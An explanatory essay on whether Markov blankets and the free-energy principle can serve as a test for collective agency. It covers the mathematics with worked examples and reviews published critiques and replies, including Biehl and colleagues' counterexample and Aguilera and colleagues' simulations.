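# Markov blankets and active inference as a test for collective agents

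## Markov blankets, free energy and the claim about groups

Philosophers have long studied collective agency, the question of when a group of agents is itself an agent, with aims and behaviour that belong to the group. Biologists face a version of it too, since a body is a group of cells. One proposed answer comes from the free-energy principle, a mathematical theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain the brain and later extended to living things in general. According to the theory, a thing that persists keeps itself statistically separate from its surroundings by a boundary called a Markov blanket, and one can describe whatever lies behind the boundary as forming beliefs about the world outside and acting on them. Proponents add that these boundaries nest, so that those of cells make up the boundary of an organ, and those of people may make up the boundary of a society.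 If that is right, looking for a group's Markov blanket could show whether the group is an agent.

People already speak of groups as agents, as when they say that a country wants something or a company is pursuing a new strategy. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that such talk is usually an approximation but still helps people predict events. Their smallest example is a learning algorithm with two parts. An "actor" chooses the action that a "critic" predicts will bring the most reward, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards that arrive. Neither part maximises reward, but together they behave as if they were a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues are concerned about larger cases, in which several AI systems inadvertently form a combined agent with goals and capabilities that no member has.

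A test for collective agency would have to exclude some groups, because a test that every crowd, market and flock passes is uninformative. It would also have to run on obtainable data, which for most groups means records of what the members did and what passed between them. And a pass should imply a falsifiable prediction about the group's future behaviour. This last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, anything counts as a perfectly rational agent if it can be credited with indifference between all outcomes, because every action is then optimal. That description is never falsified because it yields no substantive prediction. For non-trivial agency they therefore require that the agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, differ between at least two settings of the system around it. A test built on Markov blankets has to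 establish whether a blanket can support falsifiable predictions or is as uninformative as universal indifference.

### What a Markov blanket is

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning A provides no further information about B. In symbols:

p(A, B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

Umbrella sales in two neighbouring towns rise and fall together, but for someone who knows the weather, one town's sales figures don't help predict the other's.

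The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s and set them out in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In Pearl's networks, an arrow from one variable to another marks a direct influence. The Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes it conditionally independent of everything else in the network. It consists of the variable's parents (whatever directly influences it), its children (whatever it directly influences) and the children's other parents. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven variables. Variable 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and variable 4 is another parent of one of those children, so the blanket of 5 is {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Variable 1 lies outside the blanket, and anyone who knows the five blanket variables can ignore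 it when predicting variable 5.

Variable 4 is the least obvious member of that list. Suppose a lamp lights when either of two switches is on. The switches are set independently, but someone who sees the lamp lit and finds one switch off can conclude that the other is on. In the same way, knowing the value of a child makes its parents informative about one another, so a blanket that contains the child must also contain the child's other parents.

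*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) uses Markov blankets to define the boundary between a thing and the rest of the world. It sorts all the variables that describe the thing and its surroundings into four kinds. Internal states are inside the boundary, external states are outside it, and the Markov blanket between them consists of sensory states and active states. External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states. Internal states affect active states, which in turn affect external states. Internal states do not directly affect sensory states, and external states do not directly affect active states.

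Friston's example is a cell. The internal states correspond to the chemistry inside the cell, the external states to the surrounding medium, the sensory states to the surface membrane, and the active states to the actin filaments, which are protein fibres that give the cell its shape and let it move. The medium affects the cell's chemistry only through the membrane, and the chemistry affects the medium only through the filaments.

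A candle flame, on the other hand, has no Markov blanket according to Friston, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. So the definition excludes some systems, but it may not exclude many. Where parts of a system influence only their near neighbours, distant parts are independent given what lies between them, and Friston concludes that in such systems blankets are "(almost) inevitable". This helps a theory of how life begins, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to use blankets to identify agents.

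### Surprise and free energy

A few quantities from statistics link boundaries to agency. A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes in the world produce observations. It assigns a joint probability p(o, s) to every combination of an observation o and hidden causes s. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, −ln p(o). It measures how improbable the observation is, not a feeling. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, illustrate it with body temperature. Humans keep theirs near 36.5 °C, so a reading far from that value has high surprise under a model of a human body.

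Calculating surprise directly means adding up every way in which the observation could have come about, which is out of the question for all but small models. Variational free energy is a computable upper bound on it. Let q(s) be the agent's current belief about the hidden causes. Then

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief q(s) is from the posterior p(s | o), the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes after the observation. The second term is surprise. The divergence is zero when the belief and the posterior agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise. Free energy also equals the average, under q(s), of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), which depends only on the belief and the generative model.

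Heins, in *Computing the variational free energy in categorical models*, a tutorial for a Python library, works through about the smallest case there is. The world is in one of two hidden states, each with prior probability 0.5. The agent makes an observation that has probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. Multiplying gives joint probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Their sum, 0.5, is the total probability of the observation, so surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Dividing 0.4 and 0.1 by that sum gives the exact posterior, (0.8, 0.2). An agent with this belief has zero divergence and a free energy of 0.693. If the agent instead keeps its initial belief of (0.5, 0.5), its free energy is

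0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.916

The excess of 0.223 arises because the agent has not learned from the observation. An agent that drew the opposite conclusion, (0.2, 0.8), would have an even higher free energy of 1.525.

No belief brings free energy below 0.693, because beliefs affect only the divergence. Only a less surprising observation could lower it further, and there is none here, since the model gives both possible observations a probability of 0.5. If the prior is changed to 0.9 and 0.1, the first observation has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.301, while the second has a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.347. An agent that can influence what it observes then has a reason, in free-energy terms, to bring about the first. Kirchhoff and colleagues count changes in internal states, which reduce the divergence, as perception, and changes in active states,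 which alter the surprise, as action.

An agent that plans has to compare courses of action before it has any observations from them. Expected free energy is the score for this, and lower is better. For a course of action π it is

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-preference)

Information gain is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before an observation. The log-preference of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under a distribution representing what the agent prefers to observe. Suppose the two-state agent has not yet looked, has the original equal prior, and prefers the first observation to the second by 0.9 to 0.1. Looking yields an expected information gain of 0.193 and an expected log-preference of −1.204, for a score of 1.011. A second option produces the first observation nine times in ten whatever the hidden state. It teaches the agent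 nothing but has a lower score, 0.325, so the agent takes it. With no preference between the observations, looking would score 0.500 and the alternative 0.693, so the agent would look. The agent's choice therefore reveals something about its preferences.

In this example the modeller wrote the generative model down. Nobody writes one down for a cell, so the theory bases it on the cell's steady-state density. This is the unchanging probability distribution over states that a random system settles into when it keeps returning to the same range of conditions. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2021) describe the generative model as simply an interpretation of that density. States that the organism often occupies have low surprise, and one can read them as the states it expects or prefers. A group would get its generative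 model in the same way, provided that its joint behaviour settles into a stable distribution. An organism with a regulated body temperature plausibly meets that condition, but a start-up company or a crowd at a station may not.

The free-energy principle is the claim that one can describe any system that keeps a Markov blanket as minimising variational free energy. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes it as covering blanketed, self-organising systems "of any type and on any scale". The derivation needs several assumptions about the system's dynamics, and its conclusion is about how one can describe the system. Friston wrote in 2013, for example, that internal states "will appear to" minimise free energy. Active inference is the accompanying theory that perception and action both serve to lower free energy. The name also refers to a modelling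 method in which a programmer builds an agent that explicitly computes free energy. The distinction between the principle and the method matters for groups, because a simulated agent minimises free energy as a result of its programming, whereas a society or a market could do so only in the descriptive sense.

### Blankets all the way up

Two papers published in 2018 developed the claim that Markov blankets nest inside one another. Kirchhoff and colleagues argued that autonomous systems consist of Markov blankets of Markov blankets, from the parts of cells "all the way up to you and me" and outward into the environment. One of their examples is the water boatman, an insect that breathes under water from air bubbles trapped in the hairs of its abdomen. They count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not maintain itself without them. A blanket therefore does not have to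 coincide with a skin, and the theory can apply to groups only if this is so, because groups have no skin.

Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018), in *Answering Schrödinger's question*, explain how one level gives rise to the next. Each cell's surface is its blanket, and cells interact only through these surfaces, so a description of the tissue can leave out the cells' interiors and include only the blanket states. Most cells do not interact directly with most others, and this sparse pattern of influence can contain a further blanket. For example, the epithelium, the sheet of cells around an organ, stands between the organ's inner cells and the rest of the body. Coarse-graining then replaces many detailed variables with a few averages that change more slowly. These averages serve as the states of the next level, where the procedure repeats, and Ramstead and colleagues expect to find "Markov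 blankets all the way up, and all the way down". At the new level, what was purposeful activity in a single cell counts as fast random noise.

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) generalised the recursion to every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. By 2021 Ramstead and colleagues were applying it to everything "from cells to societies", and added that a group whose members share a generative model can collectively represent features of its environment. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) restates the idea more cautiously, saying that one "could" conceive of social groups and colonies as having emergent blankets.

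The argument is much better for organs than for societies. It depends on sparseness, and an organ is sparse in the right way because a layer of cells physically encloses the others. In a village where every inhabitant trades with outsiders, no group of villagers encloses the rest, so if each villager has to be either boundary or interior, the village is all boundary. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by dividing each agent's own blanket. Some of an agent's sensory and active states face the other members of the group, and some face the external environment. Under certain conditions on how the agents interact, the outward-facing states of all the members jointly form the group's blanket. Each villager is then partly boundary and partly interior, since what she tells an outsider passes through the group's blanket and what she tells a neighbour stays behind it. This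 version suits groups better, and it can fail. If an outsider overhears the neighbours, the interior affects him directly, and the outward-facing states no longer separate inside from outside.

Kirchhoff and colleagues require more than separation for a group-level blanket. They think it is meaningful to speak of one only when the collective behaviour feeds back on the members and constrains them, so that the whole minimises free energy. They concede that they have not shown that such nested structures emerge, and refer readers to separate simulations. In 2019, Ramstead and colleagues reproduced a simulation of this general kind, in which eight simulated cells move until each finds its place in a target body plan, and the free energy of the whole ensemble falls as they do so. However, the programmers had given all eight cells the same generative model, including what a cell should sense and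 signal at every position in the plan. The simulation therefore shows how individual and collective free energy can fall together when the members start with shared expectations, but it is weak evidence about traders in a market or AI agents working under different instructions.

### Necessary, sufficient or a modelling choice

Proponents' statements support different views of how Markov blankets relate to agency, and a test result means different things depending on the view.

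On one view, a system must have a Markov blanket to be an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that any living system is a Markov blanketed system, and that a cell whose blanket deteriorates ceases to exist. Applied to groups, this view implies that a group without a blanket is not an agent, but not that every group with one is. The test is useful to the extent that some groups lack a blanket.

A bolder view is that having a Markov blanket is enough to make a system an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues write in the same paper that the theory allows us to think of any system with a Markov blanket as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'". But they also consider two pendulum clocks hanging from a beam that can itself move. Given the motion of the beam, the motions of the pendulums are independent, so the beam is a Markov blanket and, taken literally, the theory implies that each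 pendulum infers the other. They call this "mere active inference" and think it unwise to call such a system autonomous. They reserve autonomy for systems that use a model of the consequences to choose between actions. A blanket alone would therefore show only that a group is at least as much of an agent as a pendulum, which doesn't address worries about a network of AI systems. *A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects outright the claim that a blanket is enough, and treats blankets as redescriptions of a kind of organisation that one has to establish on other grounds.

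The blanket may instead be a modelling choice. Ramstead and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the relevant boundary of a cognitive system depends on the phenomenon under study and the researchers' interests. Yet they also call the blanket an "ontological" boundary, which the system's own dynamics produce. The two statements are compatible if a system has many boundaries and researchers choose which to study, which is roughly the pluralism they defend. This view leaves some doubt about whether a researcher who reports a blanket around a group has found an existing boundary or imposed one.

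Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, trace the trouble to two uses of one term. "Pearl blankets" are instruments for statistical modelling, well supported by empirical work but able to settle few philosophical questions. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, and could settle such questions only with strong theoretical assumptions. Evidence that Pearl blankets are useful does not carry over to Friston blankets, and Bruineberg and colleagues charge the literature with conflating the two. They prefer to treat blankets as instruments, though according to Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, they find that view less interesting as well as less problematic.

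A Markov blanket may be useful enough for testing groups. Researchers can fit one model in which the group is a single agent behind a blanket and another in which the members act separately, and see which better predicts what the group does next. Jørgensen and colleagues already ascribe collective agency based on successful prediction, and their criterion doesn't include blankets. In this comparison, a blanket would be a proposal about which variables belong to the group, and the proposal would fail if the single-agent model predicted no better than the model of separate members.

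## The argument from boundary to inference and the assumptions it needs

A single-agent model of a group would be easier to justify if anything with a Markov blanket had to behave as though it formed beliefs and acted on them. Friston published a derivation of roughly this conclusion in 2013, and he and others have revised it several times since. Critics have found an error in the first version and restrictive assumptions in the later ones. A committee or a network of AI agents may not satisfy assumptions that are plausible for a cell.

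### From a noisy system to apparent inference

The derivation starts from a random dynamical system, a set of variables that change partly by rule and partly by chance:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the variables that describe a thing and its surroundings. The flow f(x) is the direction and speed at which those variables would change from their current state without noise, and ω is the random noise that disturbs this change. For example, if someone keeps shaking a bowl with a marble in it, the slope of the bowl supplies the flow and the shaking supplies the noise.

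The next assumption is that the system has a steady-state density p(x), which for the marble is highest near the bottom of the bowl. The flow then splits into two parts:

f(x) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(x)

The term ∇ ln p(x) is the direction in which log-probability rises most steeply. The matrix Γ, which measures the strength of the noise, turns it into a movement that climbs towards more probable states and exactly offsets the scattering effect of the noise. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, so it produces movement at right angles to the steepest climb. This movement carries the system round among equally probable states, as stirring would send the marble round the bowl at a constant height. It is called solenoidal flow, or circulation, and is absent at thermodynamic equilibrium but present in systems that a constant supply of energy keeps away from equilibrium, such as living things.

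Let e, s, a and i be the external, sensory, active and internal states. (In the formulas of the previous section, s stood for hidden causes.) The blanket condition says that e and i are conditionally independent given s and a:

p(e, i | s, a) = p(e | s, a) × p(i | s, a)

The derivation also assumes that inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket. This makes it possible to average out the external states and write equations for the internal and active states alone. If circulation does not link the different kinds of state, the equations are

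di/dt ∝ ∇ᵢ ln p(s, a, i)

da/dt ∝ ∇ₐ ln p(s, a, i)

If we ignore noise and any remaining circulation, internal and active states drift towards values that make the whole combination of states more probable, so both reduce surprise. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* presents this as the core mathematical result, which doesn't yet involve beliefs.

Beliefs enter through an interpretation. To each internal state one assigns a probability distribution over external states, q(e | i), and treats it as what the system believes when its inside is in that state. Free energy is again surprise plus the gap between belief and posterior:

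F = −ln p(s, a, i) + D[q(e | i) ‖ p(e | s, a, i)]

If the belief q always equals the posterior, the gap between free energy and surprise is zero, so a system that descends the gradient of surprise also descends the gradient of free energy. Friston's 2013 free-energy lemma asserts that, for any system of this kind, there is a q for which the flow of internal and active states can be rewritten as a descent on free energy. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* makes a more modest claim, that the mapping from internal states to beliefs is "not forced by the dynamics" and that more than one mapping would work.

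### The counterexample to the free-energy lemma

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked the 2013 argument step by step and found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. Friston's 2013 definition requires that inside and outside do not affect each other directly. Later papers define the blanket by conditional independence in the steady-state density. Friston claimed in 2019 that the first condition implies the second.

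The absence of a direct connection between inside and outside does not imply that they are conditionally independent given the blanket, nor does conditional independence imply that there is no direct connection. In one example, four variables each decay towards zero and are coupled with a strength of −2/3 wherever the blanket structure allows. Inside and outside have no direct connection, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. In another example, inside and outside affect each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but are conditionally independent because the effects happen to cancel.

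The original argument also leaves out most of the circulation. One later version explicitly assumes that circulation never links blanket states to internal or external states. Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption, combined with the restrictions on influence, turns the system into a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states. Sensory states then don't directly affect internal states, and active states don't directly affect external states, so the labels "sensory" and "active" lose much of their meaning.

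Their counterexample to the lemma itself is very simple. It has one variable of each kind, and each returns towards zero at the same rate under its own independent noise. There is only one influence between variables: the active state pushes the external state, so that

de/dt = −e + a/2 + noise

The sensory and internal states are not connected to anything. Both definitions of a blanket hold, and so do the simplified equations that the lemma starts from.

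Someone who knows the active state a should expect the external state to be around a/4, rather than a/2, because the external state lags behind. The correct belief about the external state therefore changes with the active state, but q(e | i) can depend only on the internal state, which has no connection with the active state. Whatever belief one assigns, its distance from the posterior changes with the active state, and that distance is part of free energy. A system that descended free energy would adjust its active state to reduce this distance as well as surprise. The active state in the example only reduces surprise, by drifting back to zero at a rate of 1. For a belief centred on zero, descending free energy would require a rate of 18/17, about 6 per cent faster. Other beliefs change the size of the discrepancy, but none removes it, so the lemma is false.

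The lemma was supposed to cover every system with a blanket, and this one has a blanket by either definition, even if it is arguably not much of an agent because it acts on a world it cannot sense.

Biehl and colleagues add that even where the lemma holds, the belief can be badly wrong. In their example, the four variables form a chain, with equal influence in both directions at each link. The correct belief about the external state is centred on half the sensory state. But a fixed belief that the external state is around 10 also satisfies the lemma, even though the external state is within 2.5 of zero about 95 per cent of the time. This is because the lemma constrains how free energy changes with internal and active states, and a fixed error doesn't change with either.

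One way to repair the lemma is to let q depend on the sensory and active states too. This allows q to equal the posterior, which makes the lemma trivially true. The other way, used in later papers, is to attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) take this route in *On Bayesian Mechanics*. They grant that the critique may undermine the 2013 derivation and advise against citing it for this purpose. Their version uses a synchronisation map, a function that, for each blanket state, pairs the most likely internal state with the most likely external state. Under that map, the internal state looks as if it were estimating the external state.

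Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample does not affect the new version, but they question why one should say that the inside holds the beliefs. The most likely internal state is a function of the blanket, so it can carry no information about the outside that the blanket lacks, and the actual internal state may differ from it much of the time. In a group, this would mean that an observer could work out the group's supposed beliefs from its outward-facing states alone, without looking at what the members tell each other.

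### When separation does not bring independence

The example with the leftover correlation of 0.15 might be a rare exception. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, investigated how rare by studying linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of the others plus noise. They assumed weak influences and expanded the steady-state density in powers of those influences. To a first approximation the blanket is there. At the next order a dependence between inside and outside appears, in proportion to

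(effect of s on e × effect of s on i) + (effect of a on e × effect of a on i)

The inside and outside remain dependent, even given the blanket's present state, whenever the same blanket state drives both, unless the terms cancel. Past values of that blanket state have affected both sides, and its present value does not reveal those past values.

The size of the leftover correlation depends heavily on the strength of the influences. With one variable of each kind and every permitted influence at 0.1, the correlation is about 0.005, and detecting it would take well over a hundred thousand independent observations. At that strength the objection hardly matters in practice. In the earlier example, where the influences are 2/3, the correlation is 0.15, and a few hundred observations would be enough to detect it.

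Aguilera and colleagues found some exceptions, including weakly coupled loops in which influence runs in only one direction, and systems with two layers of blanket states. The requirement about circulation was harder to satisfy, because circulation between different kinds of state disappeared only if every influence from one kind to another had an equal influence in return. An organism that affects its surroundings differently from how they affect it does not meet this condition. Aguilera and colleagues consider such asymmetry normal for living things, and it is surely normal for firms and AI agents too.

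Friston replied that linear dynamics and equilibrium describe living systems poorly, and that the principle is about systems away from equilibrium. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) report this reply in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* and test two standard non-linear models away from equilibrium. They measure conditional mutual information, which is the information that inside and outside still share once the blanket's state is known. It is zero exactly when the blanket condition holds.

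One model joins two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The blanket consists of one variable from each system, and these two variables influence each other. The other two variables in one system are the inside, and the other two in the second system are the outside. Aguilera and colleagues ran ten million simulated trajectories from random starting points and found that the shared information was close to zero, apart from sampling noise, only when the link between the systems was cut. Friston and others had earlier reported a blanket in this model, but only after approximating its density by a Gaussian, and they had not claimed one for the exact system.

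The other model is a kinetic Ising model, here a network of six units that each take the value +1 or −1. The units were updated one at a time, and each unit's new value depended probabilistically on a weighted sum of the others. The connections were sparse, with no direct link between inside and outside, and the network was small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. The network reaches equilibrium and has an exact blanket when influences between units are symmetric, but it generally has no exact blanket when they are asymmetric. Across 10,000 random choices of influences, the shared information tended to rise with entropy production, which measures how different the process would look if it ran backwards. Moving away from equilibrium therefore made a blanket less likely, which is the opposite of what Friston's reply requires.

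Both models have only six variables. Aguilera and colleagues mention this limit and say the idea that larger systems would do better is speculation.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, give an argument for that idea. They work with systems whose steady-state density is Gaussian. Given the usual restrictions on circulation, and assuming linear dynamics, they show that a system with no direct coupling between inside and outside has a blanket exactly when

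(circulation linking external to sensory states) × (dependence between sensory and internal states) = 0

Each factor is a matrix with an entry for every pair of variables. In a large system where each variable interacts with only a few neighbours, both matrices are mostly zeros, and their product tends to be zero because the non-zero entries seldom line up. For example, if two lists of ten entries each have three non-zero entries in random places, the chance that no position is non-zero in both is 29 per cent. If the lists have a hundred entries, still with three non-zero in each, the chance is 91 per cent. In non-linear systems, it also helps if the circulation between two variables does not depend on a third.

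This answers the objection about coupling well, but only for large systems with local interactions. Heins and Da Costa agree with the critics that separation does not in general imply independence, and they leave open whether real systems are local enough. Ramstead and colleagues cite a later proof that, for many such systems, the probability of a blanket approaches one as the system grows. They have in mind cases like a tissue, where most of the millions of cells never touch each other, rather than a committee, where the few members all talk to each other.

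### Average flow and actual behaviour

Aguilera and colleagues raised another problem in 2021, which would remain even if every blanket were perfect. The derivation is about average flow, meaning the average direction in which the system is moving across all the moments when the blanket is in a given state. Proponents have often read the result as a description of how the most likely state changes over time. The two quantities differ because the average leaves out the history that led to the blanket state.

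In the weakly coupled systems that meet the other assumptions, the average flow of the external states is zero to first order, while their most likely value keeps changing. Aguilera and colleagues also simulated a six-variable system, in which the path calculated from the average flow resembled a random walk, unlike the actual path of the most likely state. In the weak-coupling approximation, the two paths agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to claiming that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which gives little idea of what a particular organism will do.

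By then Friston and two colleagues had softened the claim, writing that the interpretation as inference emerges "only in expectation". Several replies also concede much to the critics. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) calls the critics' derivations "largely correct" on two points. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about the flow of the most likely state, but argue that the critics misinterpreted surprise and free energy, especially their gradients.

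Ramstead and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that in a linear system the most likely external state settles at a fixed point, so the inside has nothing to track and the free-energy principle applies but is uninformative. They regard this as intended, and describe the systems in question as very low-dimensional edge cases. That description fits the simulations better than the algebra, which assumes weak influences and allows any number of variables. The reply protects the principle but makes it somewhat less useful as a test. If the principle can apply vacuously, finding that it applies to a group is not evidence of agency until someone has shown that there was something outside the group to track.

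### Paths in place of a steady state

The newer formulation drops the steady state altogether. It assigns probabilities to whole histories, or paths, and defines the surprise of a path as

−ln p(path | starting state)

A path has low surprise if it is likely given where the system began. According to Ramstead and colleagues, the most likely path of the internal and active states, given the path of the sensory states, minimises free energy along the way. This does not require the probability density over states to settle down, so a growing start-up is no longer excluded merely because it never returns to the same range of conditions. They consider this the most general form of the free energy principle, and point out that Friston's early work was already about paths.

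Paths also help with the dispute over coupling. Suppose that inside and outside start out independent, that separate noise acts on each part of the system, and that inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket. They are then conditionally independent given the blanket's complete history. The messenger's forgetting no longer matters, because the record includes everything he told either room. This helps with groups whose communication is completely recorded, but not when only a snapshot is available.

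The path version supports the interpretation in terms of beliefs no better than the earlier version did. Ramstead and colleagues define the belief as equal to the posterior, given the sensory, active and internal states. The gap between belief and posterior in the formula for free energy is then always zero, so free energy equals surprise. Biehl and colleagues had already described this trivial repair. The path version also gives less information about how a system moves, since a class of paths may minimise free energy equally well.

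Some proponents are content with this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) likens the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action, which helps physicists simulate how a ball will fly but does not tell anyone how to throw it. The paper acknowledges that the free-energy principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement, though its application to a particular class of things may be. A test for collective agency therefore has to use a specific application of the principle.

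### What has to hold

For "this group has a blanket" to license "this group behaves as if it infers", all of the following need to be true:

- Inside and outside influence each other only through the sensory and active states.
- They are also conditionally independent given those states. This needs its own check, because a chart of who talks to whom does not establish it, least of all in a small group with strong or lopsided influences. In the path version, independence is required only given complete histories.
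- The group and its surroundings have a steady-state density, and the noise is Gaussian and has no memory. The path version drops the steady state, but still needs independent noise on the different parts.
- Circulation does not link the kinds of state that the derivation treats as unlinked. This applies only to the steady-state version.
- Each most likely internal state corresponds to one most likely external state, if the argument uses a synchronisation map. In linear systems, the construction that Aguilera and colleagues give for the map needs at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, so a village that is all boundary would fail.
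- The outside changes in ways that the inside could track, and the actual internal states stay close to the most likely ones. Otherwise the description may be true on average and still be useless for predicting what the group does next.
- The researcher fixes the mapping from internal states to beliefs before looking at the behaviour it is supposed to predict. The mathematics permits many mappings, and someone who chooses one afterwards can make almost any behaviour look like inference.

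## Choosing the variables and finding a boundary

A Markov blanket depends on which variables a researcher chooses to include. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) defines a variable's blanket only relative to a chosen set of variables. Adding a variable to the set or leaving one out can therefore change the blanket even when nothing in the world has changed. To test whether a committee has a blanket, a researcher has to first decide what to record about its members, in how much detail and over what period.

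### What goes into the record

A record of the committee could contain every word its members say, only their votes, or only the final decisions. A coarse record can miss a channel of influence, such as a conversation in the corridor that settles two votes at once. A detailed record has more variables, and checking their independence takes more data.

The period matters because groups reorganise. If a committee gets a new chair halfway through, it may have one boundary before the change and another after it, and a search over the whole record may find neither. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) describes a method for splitting a record into regimes, which are stretches of time with a constant causal structure. The method treats assigning moments to regimes as a prediction task based on Markov blankets. It worked on synthetic data and on monitoring data from IT systems, in tests with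 linear relationships and two or three regimes. Moments close to a change of regime remained hard to assign, so it may be hard to tell exactly when a group forms or breaks up.

The researcher must also decide whether to require independence at one moment or across histories. Suppose a coordinator tosses a coin every morning and sends the result to two teams, which both act on it the next day. The teams' actions always match, and today's toss doesn't explain why. But if we also know yesterday's toss, neither team's actions tell us anything more about the other's. The coordinator is therefore a blanket between the teams across histories, but not at a single moment. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that this is the usual situation.

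Histories need much more data, though. Three yes-or-no blanket variables have 8 possible combinations at one moment and more than a billion possible histories over ten moments, so in practice the researcher has to shorten the history or summarise it. *Causal blankets* describes a summary that keeps only the differences in the past that affect what happens next. The method doesn't need a steady state. Every random process with two parts has a blanket of this kind, so finding one reveals nothing about whether either part is an agent.

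### Four variables in a ring

A small example shows how much can depend on a single missing variable. Take one external, one sensory, one internal and one active variable (e, s, i and a), each with an average of zero, and suppose that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution with this inverse covariance matrix P:

| | e | s | i | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 2 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| **s** | −0.9 | 2 | −0.9 | 0 |
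| **i** | 0 | −0.9 | 2 | −0.9 |
| **a** | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 2 |

The non-zero entries off the diagonal form a ring, from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external. The partial correlation of two variables is the correlation that remains between them for someone who knows the others. For variables j and k it is

ρ = −P_jk / √(P_jj × P_kk)

Neighbours in the ring have a partial correlation of 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. The entry for e and i is zero, so their partial correlation is also zero, which for Gaussian variables means they are conditionally independent. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the blanket condition requires exactly this zero in a Gaussian system. The sensory and active variables therefore form a blanket.

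Now suppose that nobody recorded the active variable. The inverse covariance matrix for the other three is not the old matrix with a row and a column deleted, because e and i still have a connection through a. Each entry changes according to the rule

new P_jk = P_jk − (P_ja × P_ak) / P_aa

For the entries that matter here, this gives

new P_ei = 0 − (−0.9 × −0.9) / 2 = −0.405

new P_ee = new P_ii = 2 − 0.81 / 2 = 1.595

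The partial correlation of inside and outside, given the sensory variable, is therefore 0.405 / 1.595, or about 0.25. Around 120 independent observations would usually be enough to detect it. A researcher who detected it would report, correctly for the three recorded variables, that the sensory variable does not separate inside from outside. Among these variables, the blanket of i is s and e together, so the outside variable is now part of the boundary and none of them lies beyond it.

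Measuring the active variable poorly causes a milder version of the same problem. If the measurement contains random error with the same variance as the variable itself, the partial correlation is about 0.18 instead of zero. But some losses of detail do no harm. In this example, recording only the total, s + a, is enough to separate inside from outside, because e and i each depend equally on s and a. The total would not be enough if e depended mainly on s and i mainly on a.

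Leaving out a variable can also make a boundary appear. In the earlier example of two switches and a lamp, the switches are independent when the lamp is left out, but each is in the other's blanket once the lamp is included. Changing the list of variables can therefore change whether a researcher finds a boundary. The matrix also doesn't show which blanket variables are sensory and which are active, because it is symmetric and the distinction depends on the direction of influence. The researcher has to learn that direction from timing or experiments.

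### A boundary in a primordial soup

In 2013, Friston simulated what he called a primordial soup to try to show that boundaries form by themselves. The soup contained 128 particles, each with a position, a velocity and three electrochemical states. These states followed the chaotic Lorenz equations and responded to the average state of all particles within a distance of one unit. Particles repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly when their electrochemical states were synchronised. Friction slowed them down, and a general pull drew them towards the centre. Friston also chose a third of the particles at random and prevented them from influencing the electrochemical states of the others.

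After 2,048 simulated seconds, he recorded the couplings in a matrix A. An entry is 1 if one particle had been able to influence another at least once in the last 256 seconds, and 0 otherwise. He then calculated

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where A marks each particle's children, Aᵀ its parents, and AᵀA the parents of its children. Given any choice of internal particles, B identifies their blanket. To choose them, Friston used the principal eigenvector of B, which gives each particle a score for how strongly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. The eight particles with the highest scores became the inside.

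Friston chose the number eight, and the number chosen can determine whether any particles are left outside. In a chain of seven particles, each coupled in both directions to its immediate neighbours, the middle particle, number 4, has the highest score. If only particle 4 is inside, its blanket consists of its neighbours, 3 and 5, and the particles that also influence them, 2 and 6, which leaves 1 and 7 outside. But if the three highest-scoring particles (3, 4 and 5) are inside, all the others belong to the blanket and there is no outside.

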